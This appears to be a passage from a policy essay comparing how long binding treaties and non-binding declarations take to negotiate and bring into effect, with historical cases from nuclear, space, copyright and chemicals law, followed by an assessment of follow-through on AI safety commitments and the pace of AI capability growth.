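Most of that difference comes from the starting date. The Council of Europe's 56 months include more than two years of preparatory study, while UNESCO commissioned its preliminary study before its mandate. UNESCO's recommendation took 24 months and the Council of Europe's convention took 28, counting from when each organisation began negotiating or drafting a text.

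Some of the remaining four months may be due to which states took part. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and didn't return until 2023, so it was absent from the UNESCO talks. In the Council of Europe's talks in Strasbourg, it was at the centre of the hardest dispute, over private companies. But UNESCO had 193 member states to satisfy, more than three times as many as took part in Strasbourg.

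Legal form caused at least one delay in Strasbourg, because the European Commission had to wait for authority to negotiate a binding agreement. A non-binding text would probably have required a simpler procedure. So form may well account for the whole four-month gap between the two negotiations, or for more than that if other differences between them made the convention quicker to negotiate.

UNESCO's convention on the diversity of cultural expressions is a closer match in organisation and procedure, though it covers a different subject. The General Conference asked for the convention in October 2003 and adopted it in October 2005, over American opposition, so it also took 24 months. It needed a two-thirds majority, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority, but the higher threshold did not delay it. The convention then took another 17 months to enter into force.

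The General Conference normally meets every two years, which limits what we can learn from this pair. A draft that is ready early has to wait for the next conference, as the AI recommendation did from July to November 2021. If making a text non-binding shortens drafting by three or four months, the adoption date may not change. The conference schedule seems to have affected how long both texts took more than legal form did.

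### A declaration that took 22 years

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples shows that a non-binding text can take more than 20 years to complete. A UN working group of experts began drafting it in 1985 and finished in 1993. Governments started negotiating in 1995, and in the first nine years they provisionally agreed on only two of the draft's 45 articles. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 13 September 2007, by 144 votes to 4, with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States against.

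The main disputes were over self-determination, land and natural resources. Some governments feared that Indigenous groups would use the declaration to claim territory or a veto over mining and other projects. Even after the Human Rights Council approved the text in 2006, African governments delayed it for most of another year and secured a clause protecting the territorial integrity of states. They clearly thought that even a non-binding text could do harm. In terms of Fearon's bargaining model, holding out was worthwhile because they expected the wording to affect them for a long time.

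The ILO was meanwhile writing a treaty on much the same subject. It began revising an older convention on Indigenous peoples in 1986 and adopted the new one less than three years later, in June 1989. The treaty entered into force in September 1991, after only two ratifications, and so bound its first parties 16 years before the Assembly adopted the declaration.

The ILO negotiated its Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention much faster than the UN negotiated its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, partly because governments at the ILO could set aside the hardest question, self-determination. The convention uses the word "peoples" with the proviso that this has no implications for the rights the term may carry in international law. The ILO also has a fixed timetable of two conference discussions followed by a vote, so opponents can't prolong the talks indefinitely. Only about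 two dozen states have joined the convention, while 144 governments supported the declaration, which went much further on self-determination.

### Treaties in a hurry

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and no International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treaty required it to warn its neighbours.

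The IAEA's board took up the problem on 21 May, and government experts met in Vienna in July and August. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and the other on assistance after them. The conventions took just over four months from the board's decision, a few weeks less than the UK needed for the Bletchley Declaration.

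The notification convention took effect almost immediately. IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that it entered into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after three states had consented to be bound. They could do so on the day the convention opened for signature because its rules allowed consent by signature alone. Although the convention needed only three states to enter into force, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties.

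Urgency contributed a lot to this speed. On 14 May, less than three weeks after the explosion, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international warning system, so the most likely opponent was already in favour. The experts could also build on two sets of non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had developed in 1983 and 1984. One covered mutual assistance in an emergency, and the other covered which events to report and what information to exchange when a release might cross a border. The IAEA's published record of the negotiations reprints both alongside the working drafts. Including that earlier work, the conventions took about three years, so part of their speed came from existing soft law.

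The content was also fairly undemanding. A duty to report an accident can embarrass a government, but it doesn't require new spending on reactors or allow foreign inspectors into them. The most sensitive question was whether states also had to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The convention allows them to but doesn't require it, and the nuclear-armed states declared separately that they intended to. Negotiators thus put the duty everyone could accept into the treaty and dealt with the rest through voluntary statements.

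States took much longer to agree on the safety of nuclear power plants themselves. They adopted a convention in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. They used the same agency and legal form as in 1986, but they were now writing rules on how to run a plant, and the shock of Chernobyl had faded. We can't tell from the two 1986 conventions which of these changes mattered more.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 gives somewhat better evidence of the effect of content, because the proposal changed while the legal form and the main negotiating states stayed the same. In August 1962, talks on a complete ban were still deadlocked over inspections, so the United States and the United Kingdom offered an alternative draft that banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which monitors could detect from a distance. The Soviet government rejected it at the time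 but accepted the idea of a partial ban in early July 1963. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the text ten days later.

The final talks on the treaty took ten days, but most of the wording was almost a year old and the argument behind it was about six years old. The delegations still settled quickly once they left underground tests out of the ban, and they did not have to make the treaty non-binding to do so. A non-binding promise to stop all testing would have left the United States with the same worry about hidden underground explosions.

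Ratification was quick too. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, eleven weeks after the initialling, because only the three states that had negotiated it had to ratify it. More than 100 others joined later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had probably made all three governments more eager for an agreement, so urgency may also explain some of the speed.

These treaties show that states can negotiate a binding agreement quickly, but they are exceptional and so a poor basis for planning how long another negotiation will take.

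### Would a recommendation have helped blind readers sooner?

Most negotiations leave no record of how much time another legal form might have saved, but members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright, argued about this for years.

People who can't read ordinary print need books in Braille, audio or other accessible formats. In many countries, copyright law stopped charities from making these copies without permission or from sending them abroad. *WIPO Proposals Would Open Cross-Border Access To Materials For Print Disabled* (Mara, 2010) gives the example of a Harry Potter book. Because organisations around the world could not share their versions, they had to produce five English Braille editions and eight English audio versions, at about $5,000 each.

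In July 2008 the World Blind Union and the advocacy group KEI brought experts together in Washington to draft a treaty, according to KEI's *April 2011 report on negotiations for a WIPO copyright treaty* (2011). Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay submitted the draft to WIPO's copyright committee in May 2009. It would have required countries to allow accessible copies and let organisations exchange them across borders.

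The United States preferred to start with a non-binding text. In December 2009 its delegation proposed consultations on a joint recommendation, which "could be a step toward the development of a treaty", according to extracts published by the digital rights group EFF. It presented a draft in May 2010 and told reporters that this was meant as a "faster" solution. Chris Friend of the World Blind Union replied that it would only lead to "more procrastination". The governments behind the treaty proposed a timetable that would have completed it by the spring of 2012.

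KEI tried to settle the factual question by listing how long earlier negotiations, mostly on intellectual property, had taken. It gave the American view that treaties take a very long time to negotiate, ratify and implement, and its own side's reply that a recommendation could take almost as long. The table below sorts KEI's list by legal form, counting two treaties from 1996 as one negotiation and leaving out a WTO waiver that fits neither column.

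| Time to negotiate the text | Treaties | Non-binding texts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 years | 5 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 years | 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 years | 3 | 0 |

The list gives both sides some support. The treaties rarely took "a very long time", but the non-binding texts were generally quicker, perhaps by a year. Four non-binding texts are too few to be confident about that, and the list includes only successful talks. KEI also supported the treaty, and its timings sometimes made treaties look quicker. It timed the Patent Law Treaty from 1998, although WIPO had first proposed it in 1983. It put the WTO's agreement on intellectual property at three and a half years, although the dates it gives, April 1989 and December 1993, are more than four and a half years apart.

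A declaration can also be quick because it leaves out a difficult question. WTO members negotiated the 2001 Doha Declaration on patents and public health in nine months. They postponed the question of how countries without drug factories could import cheap medicines, and took another 20 months to agree on it.

The American proposal on books was similar. According to WIPO's *Report* (2010) on the committee's meeting that June, the EU, which had offered its own recommendation, expected a non-binding text to bring "real and rapid progress". Italy argued that a treaty needed more time because the existing drafts raised hard legal questions, such as whether organisations for the blind could break digital locks on e-books and whether the new rights would override contracts with publishers. Those questions concern content, so governments would also have had to answer them in a recommendation that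 covered the same issues.

The American draft avoided them by covering less. It dealt with imports and exports and did not oblige countries to create copyright exceptions at home. It also left out digital locks, which the American delegation did not consider a proven obstacle for blind readers. If WIPO had adopted the draft within a year, it would have counted as a quick non-binding text, but a treaty limited to the same few points might have been nearly as quick.

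Several governments wanted both a nonbinding text and a treaty. Turkey suggested a rapid recommendation followed by a treaty, and Russia warned that the committee might otherwise spend another 15 years on the subject. Barbados could accept the American text as a complement to a treaty but doubted that it would bring a quicker solution.

Treaty supporters thought that adopting a recommendation first could delay the treaty. KEI's *Costs and Benefits of the US Proposal to WIPO SCCR* predicted that publishers would insist on waiting years to see how the recommendation worked. By then the committee would have moved on to other subjects, and campaigners would have to educate a new generation of negotiators. Boing Boing's *US, EU want to delay copyright treaty to help blind people* (2011) gives this fear some support. It quotes a claim by KEI's James Love that the EU had proposed waiting three to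 five years before even considering a treaty. Love was campaigning for the treaty, so his claim is weak evidence of what the EU intended.

The risk arises only when states use a declaration as a first step toward a treaty. The IAEA's guidelines helped negotiators after Chernobyl because the accident had made a treaty urgent. Nothing comparable was likely to happen in copyright, where an early recommendation could have relieved the pressure on governments to do more.

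### Drafting without deciding the form

In early 2011 a small group of countries began combining the rival proposals. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Common Text Emerges On Copyright Exceptions For The Blind* (2011), the United States and Brazil started the informal talks. By June the group had a seven-page paper backed by the EU, the United States, Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Mexico and Paraguay. KEI's *Non paper distributed at SCCR 22 at 1pm on Friday, on disabilities* called it a major breakthrough that resolved many of the most difficult issues among those countries. The countries had not yet decided whether the text would be a recommendation, a treaty or an unspecified "instrument".

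The paper is useful evidence because these governments agreed on much of the substance without knowing whether the text would bind them. Justin Hughes, the lead American negotiator, confirms that the single text begun in early 2011 became the treaty (Hughes 2013). If binding status had made every clause much harder to accept, the negotiators would probably have struggled to agree on this much while a treaty was still possible. But some of them may have compromised more readily because they expected a recommendation, and there is no record of how many did.

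Negotiators still spent time arguing over legal form itself. A representative of the International Publishers Association said in 2010 that governments might be far closer on substance than on form. A recommendation would have removed the main American and European objection, but Brazil, the African governments and the World Blind Union would have objected instead.

Intellectual Property Watch's *US Isolated In Opposition To WIPO Treaty For The Blind, Group Says* (2012) reports a World Blind Union statement that the EU accepted the idea of a treaty in November 2012, after years of campaigning in the European Parliament, leaving the United States isolated. The United States agreed to a treaty the next month, and WIPO's members decided to hold a final conference. In April 2013, the WIPO draft that delegates were using was still titled *Draft Text of an International Instrument/Treaty on Limitations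 and Exceptions* (2013). They adopted the Marrakesh Treaty on 27 June.

That was four years and one month after Brazil and its partners submitted the first draft, and more than a year after their target. The treaty needed 20 ratifications and entered into force on 30 September 2016, three years and three months later. *The Marrakesh Treaty Implementation Act* (Library of Congress, 2018) reports that the US president did not sign the necessary changes to US law until October 2018, and that the United States had not yet deposited its ratification.

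The American prediction was right about the total, which came to more than seven years. But a recommendation might not have saved much of the first four. The earliest realistic chance to adopt the common text as a recommendation was probably WIPO's assembly in autumn 2011, about 21 months before the Marrakesh conference. At that point no African or Asian government had sponsored the text, and it did not yet define "print disabilities", the term that determined who would benefit. Resolving those points would have taken some of the 21 months whatever the legal form.

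The American argument is much stronger for the 39 months after adoption. Kaminski and Yanisky-Ravid note that in December 2012, while agreeing to a treaty, the US delegation still maintained that a recommendation would work better and faster because countries could follow it without a long ratification process. If WIPO had adopted the same text in Marrakesh as a recommendation, no government would have had to wait for 20 others before the text took effect. Kaminski and Yanisky-Ravid reply that fewer governments might then have acted on it, but that is an argument about compliance and doesn't change how long the treaty took to enter into force.

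### How much is left for legal form?

The cases are easier to compare when negotiating time and the wait for entry into force are kept apart.

| Text | Binding? | Negotiation | Wait after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI | No | 24 months | None |
| UNESCO cultural diversity convention | Yes | 24 months | 17 months |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes | 28 months | At least 32 months |
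| Declaration on Indigenous peoples | No | 22 years | None |
| ILO convention on Indigenous peoples | Yes | Under 3 years | 26 months |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | Yes | 4 months | 1 month |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | 10 days, after years of talks | 11 weeks |
| Marrakesh Treaty | Yes | 4 years and 1 month | 3 years and 3 months |

An average of the third column would mean little, because several of these texts were included for being unusually fast or slow. Comparing the most similar texts is more informative. The two UNESCO texts took equally long, and the Council of Europe took four months longer than UNESCO, counting from when each began work on a text. KEI's list suggests a difference of about a year, but it does not adjust for content. For texts of similar ambition, it seems reasonable to guess that a declaration saves a few months of negotiation, and perhaps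 up to a year. The evidence is too limited for a more precise estimate, and the saving could vanish on a subject where governments fear even non-binding wording.

This is much less than the 23-month gap between the Bletchley Declaration, which took five months, and the Council of Europe's text, which took 28. Most of that gap probably comes from what governments had to agree to in each text and from a summit date that the UK had fixed in advance. The UK could not have produced the Council of Europe's text in five months by calling it a declaration, because officials would still have had to settle the disputes over private companies and national security or leave those subjects out.

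The wait after adoption results directly from legal form, and content and urgency can shorten it but not remove it. It made up 44 percent of the time from first draft to entry into force for the Marrakesh treaty, and 41 percent for the cultural diversity convention. But the states that write a treaty have considerable control over the length of the wait. With entry-into-force rules like those of the notification convention or the test ban, a treaty can take effect nearly as soon as a declaration, at least among the first few states to join.

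## What follows a quick declaration?

A quick declaration helps only if somebody then acts on it. For three recent AI texts, the first identifiable step came six to 18 months later.

| Text | Adopted | First step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent on AI safety science | 21 May 2024 | Governments launch a network of institutes, 21 November 2024 | 6 months |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Deadline for companies' safety frameworks, 10 February 2025 | Under 9 months |
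| G7 Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | First company reports, April 2025 | About 18 months |

Although the G7 skipped ratification, its first reports took almost as long to arrive as the typical treaty outside intellectual property in KEI's table took to enter into force. This comparison slightly favors treaties, because their parties may need more time to act after entry into force.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

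In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what it would do if they were reached. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below these thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

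The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and gave none of them better than a B-minus. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Ten companies had therefore published something relevant, which fits *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. By March 2025 the list included 12 frameworks, ten from original signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. METR did not count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, whose framework covered AI on its devices.

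The total was still 12 in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Five other signatories, including Mistral in France, had not published one either. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

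The promise to publish probably changed what some companies did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, which is hard to explain without the deadline. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies before Seoul. The commitments therefore prompted nine frameworks at most.

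Publishing a document was also the easiest part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each framework contains, so readers can count how many companies had written down the main promises.

| Seoul signatories in December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All signatories | 20 |
| With a published framework | 12 |
| With capability thresholds in the framework | 9 |
| With thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

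The last six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 the first four of these had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute graded nine companies, but not G42 or Microsoft.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has campaigned for years for stronger action on catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its grades, the best of which was a C-plus, partly reflect those views. Whether a company has published a framework is much less a matter of opinion. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it doesn't explain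 why Mistral hasn't published the document it promised.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scale is demanding, and the team accepts that a young field might be expected to do badly on it. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have promised a good deal more without inventing anything.

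The frameworks' wording is a bigger problem than their scores. Most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and several measure risk relative to their competitors. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whether a company has broken its promise. The study covers only what companies wrote down, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

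### Eighteen months to the first Hiroshima reports

The G7's code of conduct had no way to check whether companies followed it, and in March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to find one. The OECD tried out a questionnaire with companies, and the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) followed in October. The final questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025. The first reports were due on 15 April, and the OECD published 19 of them that month.

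Companies therefore had no questionnaire to fill in for the first 15 of the 18 months. Once they had one, they completed it in about ten weeks. The G7 agreed the code in five months partly by leaving monitoring for later, then spent three times as long working out a modest form of it. Drafters of a treaty with a reporting duty would probably have had to do much of that work before adoption.

The number of reports is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the 19, but also a preparatory school and an education service. At least seven of the others were Japanese companies, perhaps because Japan had led the process. The first round eventually produced 25 reports. Of the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only three had submitted one by June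 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries.

A report is also a company's own description of its practices. It gives outsiders something new to compare and criticise, but it can't show that the company follows the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a second version that is also open to organisations that only use or supply advanced AI. The second version will probably attract more reports, and the total will then be an even worse guide to how many frontier developers take part.

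### A network that outlived a change of government

Governments moved faster when they could rely on their own agencies. At the Seoul summit, they issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco, with nine countries and the European Commission as members. Institutes had already run a joint testing exercise, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the exercise's findings along with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

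Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The Seoul statement could therefore form the network by connecting existing bodies, without any legislature having to approve anything.

Agreeing on methods took much longer. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, members accepted some general principles, such as that evaluators should explain their methods and report how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that they had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. The network completed its first guidance document only in the summer of 2026, about two years after Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026),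 the guidance helps outside evaluators choose benchmarks, compare results and draw out a model's full capabilities. This is useful technical work, but it does not set a shared limit on risk. Members left AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, for later guidance, although companies were already selling them widely.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to shifting priorities. The Trump administration's dislike of safety language may have played a part, though that is a guess. The United States remained a member, even though the same administration had refused to sign the Paris statement earlier that year. Because the group was informal, its members could drop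 the word "safety" without the formal amendment that a treaty might have required.

### How long until a treaty?

If a quick declaration prepares the way for a treaty, it might save time later even when little happens at first. The record of earlier declarations is very uneven:

| Non-binding text | Treaty on the same subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on racial discrimination, November 1963 | December 1965 | 2 years |
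| Declaration on outer space, December 1963 | December 1966 | 3 years |
| Consent procedure for hazardous chemicals, May 1989 | September 1998 | 9 years |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, December 1948 | Two covenants, December 1966 | 18 years |
| Forest Principles, June 1992 | None | 34 years so far |

The dates are when each declaration and treaty was adopted. They can't show whether the declaration helped, because without it states might have agreed the same treaty sooner, later or never. Judging that requires looking at what negotiators reused from the declaration and what they still had to argue about.

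### Wording that carried over into space law

In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that states adopt binding principles for activities in outer space. The United States preferred a General Assembly resolution. The Soviet draft also reserved space activities for governments. Washington would not accept this because AT&T was about to launch Telstar, a private communications satellite. The two sides eventually agreed that companies could operate in space if a state authorised and supervised them and took responsibility for what they did. The Assembly adopted the declaration unanimously on 13 December 1963.

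The United States and the Soviet Union submitted draft treaties in June 1966, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text of the Outer Space Treaty on 19 December. States could sign it from January 1967, and it entered into force that October, after five states, including the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, had ratified it.

| Subject | 1963 declaration | 1967 treaty |
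|---|---|---|
| Claims to territory | No state may claim outer space or the Moon | Nearly the same words |
| Private companies | A state must authorise and supervise them | The same rule |
| Damage | The launching state is liable | The same rule, slightly expanded |
| Astronauts | "Envoys of mankind", whom states must help in an emergency | The same rule, slightly expanded |
| Weapons | Nothing | No nuclear weapons in orbit, no military bases on the Moon |
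| Observing other states' flights | Nothing | States must consider requests on an equal basis |
| Visits to bases on the Moon | Nothing | Other parties may visit, with notice |

Eight of the treaty's 13 substantive articles come largely from the declaration. The rule against nuclear weapons in orbit also followed a non-binding text, a separate General Assembly resolution of October 1963. Negotiators in 1966 argued mostly about the new parts. For example, the Soviet Union wanted any country that let one state track spacecraft from its territory to give other states the same right. It settled for a duty to consider their requests.

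This is good evidence that the declaration saved bargaining in 1966, because the dispute over private companies had taken up much of the earlier talks and states didn't have to repeat it. It is weaker evidence that the declaration saved time overall. States spent 18 months negotiating the declaration and six negotiating the treaty, a total of two years spread over four and a half. The Soviet Union had wanted a binding text from the start, so a treaty might have been possible in 1963 if the United States had agreed to one.

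By 1966, the two governments also had a strong reason, unrelated to the declaration, to want a treaty. Both were preparing to send people to the Moon, and neither wanted the other to claim it or put weapons there.

### A working procedure for chemicals

The chemicals case involved an institution as well as a text. Many developing countries were importing pesticides that richer countries had banned at home, often without knowing about the bans. In 1989 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. When a government banned or severely restricted a chemical, the two agencies sent information about it to other governments. Each importing country could then accept the chemical, refuse it or set conditions, and exporting countries were supposed to respect the decision.

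UNEP's governing council called for a binding version of the voluntary procedure in May 1995, and states adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998. They kept the basic sequence of notice, information and decision, the national offices that handled these decisions, and the joint role of the two agencies. The convention's first list of 27 chemicals also came from the voluntary procedure. Negotiators could draw on several years of practice, and governments already had staff who knew how the system worked.

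But governments changed some of the old rules when they made them binding. Under the voluntary procedure, one country's ban was enough to include a chemical. Under the convention, countries in at least two regions must have acted, and the parties must then agree by consensus to list the chemical. Governments seem to have been more careful about which chemicals to include once exporters would be legally required to comply, so they had to renegotiate some of what they had already settled.

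Comparison with the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants gives a rough idea of how much time the earlier procedure saved. UNEP also organised those talks, many of the same governments took part, and both conventions needed five negotiating sessions. The Stockholm negotiators had no comparable voluntary system to build on.

| Convention | Mandate | Adoption | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
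| Rotterdam | May 1995 | September 1998 | 3 years and 3 months |
| Stockholm | February 1997 | May 2001 | 4 years and 3 months |

The Rotterdam talks were a year shorter than the Stockholm talks, but even that probably overstates the time saved. In the Stockholm talks, governments had to agree to stop making and using certain chemicals and to discuss who would pay for it. Those questions are harder than whether to ask before exporting, and they would have lengthened the talks anyway.

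The voluntary procedure was more clearly helpful after states adopted the Rotterdam Convention. The convention did not enter into force until February 2004, almost five and a half years later, but states had agreed at the signing conference to run the procedure voluntarily under the new rules in the meantime. Importing countries could therefore use most of the system while they waited for ratifications. Such an arrangement needs an organisation that is already doing the work, which a declaration of principles alone does not provide.

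### The forest treaty that never came

In July 1990 G7 leaders called for a global agreement on forests by 1992. They hoped to have a treaty ready for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where states did open treaties on climate change and biodiversity for signature. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected. In their view, countries that had cut down many of their own forests were trying to restrict how developing countries used theirs, while offering little money in return.

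States settled for the Forest Principles, whose full title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement". The text affirms each country's right to use its forests according to its own policies and also calls for sustainable management, which gives both sides something but does little to reconcile them.

Governments then discussed a treaty in a UN panel from 1995 to 1997, a UN forum from 1997 to 2000, and then the permanent UN Forum on Forests. Over that time Malaysia came to favour a treaty and the United States came to oppose one. In 2007 states agreed on a second text, the Non-Legally Binding Instrument on All Types of Forests. In 2015 they again declined to begin treaty talks.

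The Forest Principles are not to blame for this. States chose a declaration because they had already failed to agree on a treaty, and the same governments would have objected to a treaty even without the Principles. The Principles may have made matters slightly worse by giving opponents a text to point to whenever someone asked for more. KEI feared that a recommendation on books for blind readers would have the same effect.

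### When states use soft law against hard law

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) offers an explanation for why some declarations lead to treaties and others don't. Earlier scholars had mostly treated binding and non-binding texts as alternatives or as complements, with a declaration leading to a treaty or filling in its details. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states also use one to undermine the other. A government that dislikes an existing rule can promote a competing text in a forum where it has more support.

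They expect texts to build on one another when powerful states agree on a common approach, and to conflict when those states disagree about how to share the benefits and burdens. Even when powerful states agree, smaller states that would lose out may resist by turning to soft law in other forums.

Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, had long written voluntary food standards. In 1995 a new WTO agreement gave those standards weight in trade disputes, and governments began to fight much harder over them. A text can therefore stay non-binding but lose the easier bargaining expected of it. Shaffer and Pollack also find the opposite effect, in which a binding rule becomes less clear and easier to avoid as conflicting texts accumulate.

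Their argument fits the space case well. The two superpowers agreed on the main points, and the treaty followed the declaration closely. The argument fits the forest case less well. Developing countries did use a non-binding text to resist what the G7 wanted, but the Principles took the place of a forest treaty, so there was no treaty for them to undermine.

The argument also makes it harder to credit declarations for the treaties that follow them. If agreement among powerful states produces both an easy declaration and a later treaty, the two will tend to appear together even if the declaration does nothing to cause the treaty. The cases suggest that a declaration can save later negotiators from repeating an argument, but they don't show that it creates the will to negotiate a treaty. The five texts also aren't a fair sample, because people remember the declarations that became famous treaties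 and forget most of the others.

Voluntary promises on AI have so far led to national and regional law sooner than to a treaty. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to regulators. Mistral has signed the code, so it has agreed to give the EU's AI Office the kind of document it has not published under the Seoul commitments. Lawmakers could write these rules more easily because several companies already had frameworks to copy from. The first of those frameworks dates from September 2023, so the idea is older than the Seoul commitments.

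What happened to Codex standards could happen to these frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company in California now risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That gives it reason to take the framework seriously, but also to promise less in it. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but had also weakened their promises to pause. Some cited competition as the reason for the weaker promises, and nobody has shown that the threat of fines contributed.

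## How quickly can an agreed text be changed as AI advances?

States can change a declaration on the day they agree on new wording, and a few treaties let their parties tighten binding rules in under a year, but AI is advancing faster than that. How much this matters depends on the provisions, since some become outdated within months and others stay useful for decades.

### Measuring the pace of AI

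The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls about threefold in the five months the UK needed to produce the Bletchley Declaration, and about seventyfold in the 20 months the EU took to ratify the Council of Europe's convention.

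The cost of achieving a given score falls by about 75-fold a year when the score is new, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A capability that only the best models have when talks open may therefore cost a fifth or a sixth as much five months later. Negotiators who assume that only a few rich companies can afford a dangerous capability may be wrong before anyone signs the text.

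The 13-fold figure is a rough estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites others that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Epoch's measure tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score, so it leaves out anything that models could not do before. It also excludes what users spend on checking a model's work.

METR measures the best models by their time horizon, which is the length of task it expects a model to complete half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every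 3.6 months.

The table applies both rates to periods from earlier negotiations.

| Period | Cost of a fixed score | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Bletchley Declaration) | 3 times lower | 2.6 times longer |
| 12 months (New Delhi declaration) | 13 times lower | 10 times longer |
| 20 months (EU ratification of the convention) | 70 times lower | 47 times longer |
| 28 months (negotiation of the convention) | 400 times lower | 220 times longer |

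The last row is the least reliable, because costs fall more slowly as a score gets older and nobody knows whether task lengths will keep doubling at this rate.

A working week on METR's scale also differs from a week of ordinary office work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, so they need longer than someone who already knows the project. Faisal reports that most of the human times for the newest tasks are estimates.

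Models do worse when the work needs judgment. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the results good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, he puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. If he is right, there is more time to update rules about AI in ordinary workplaces than the table suggests. The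 argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where success is easy to check and METR's tasks are closer to real attacks.

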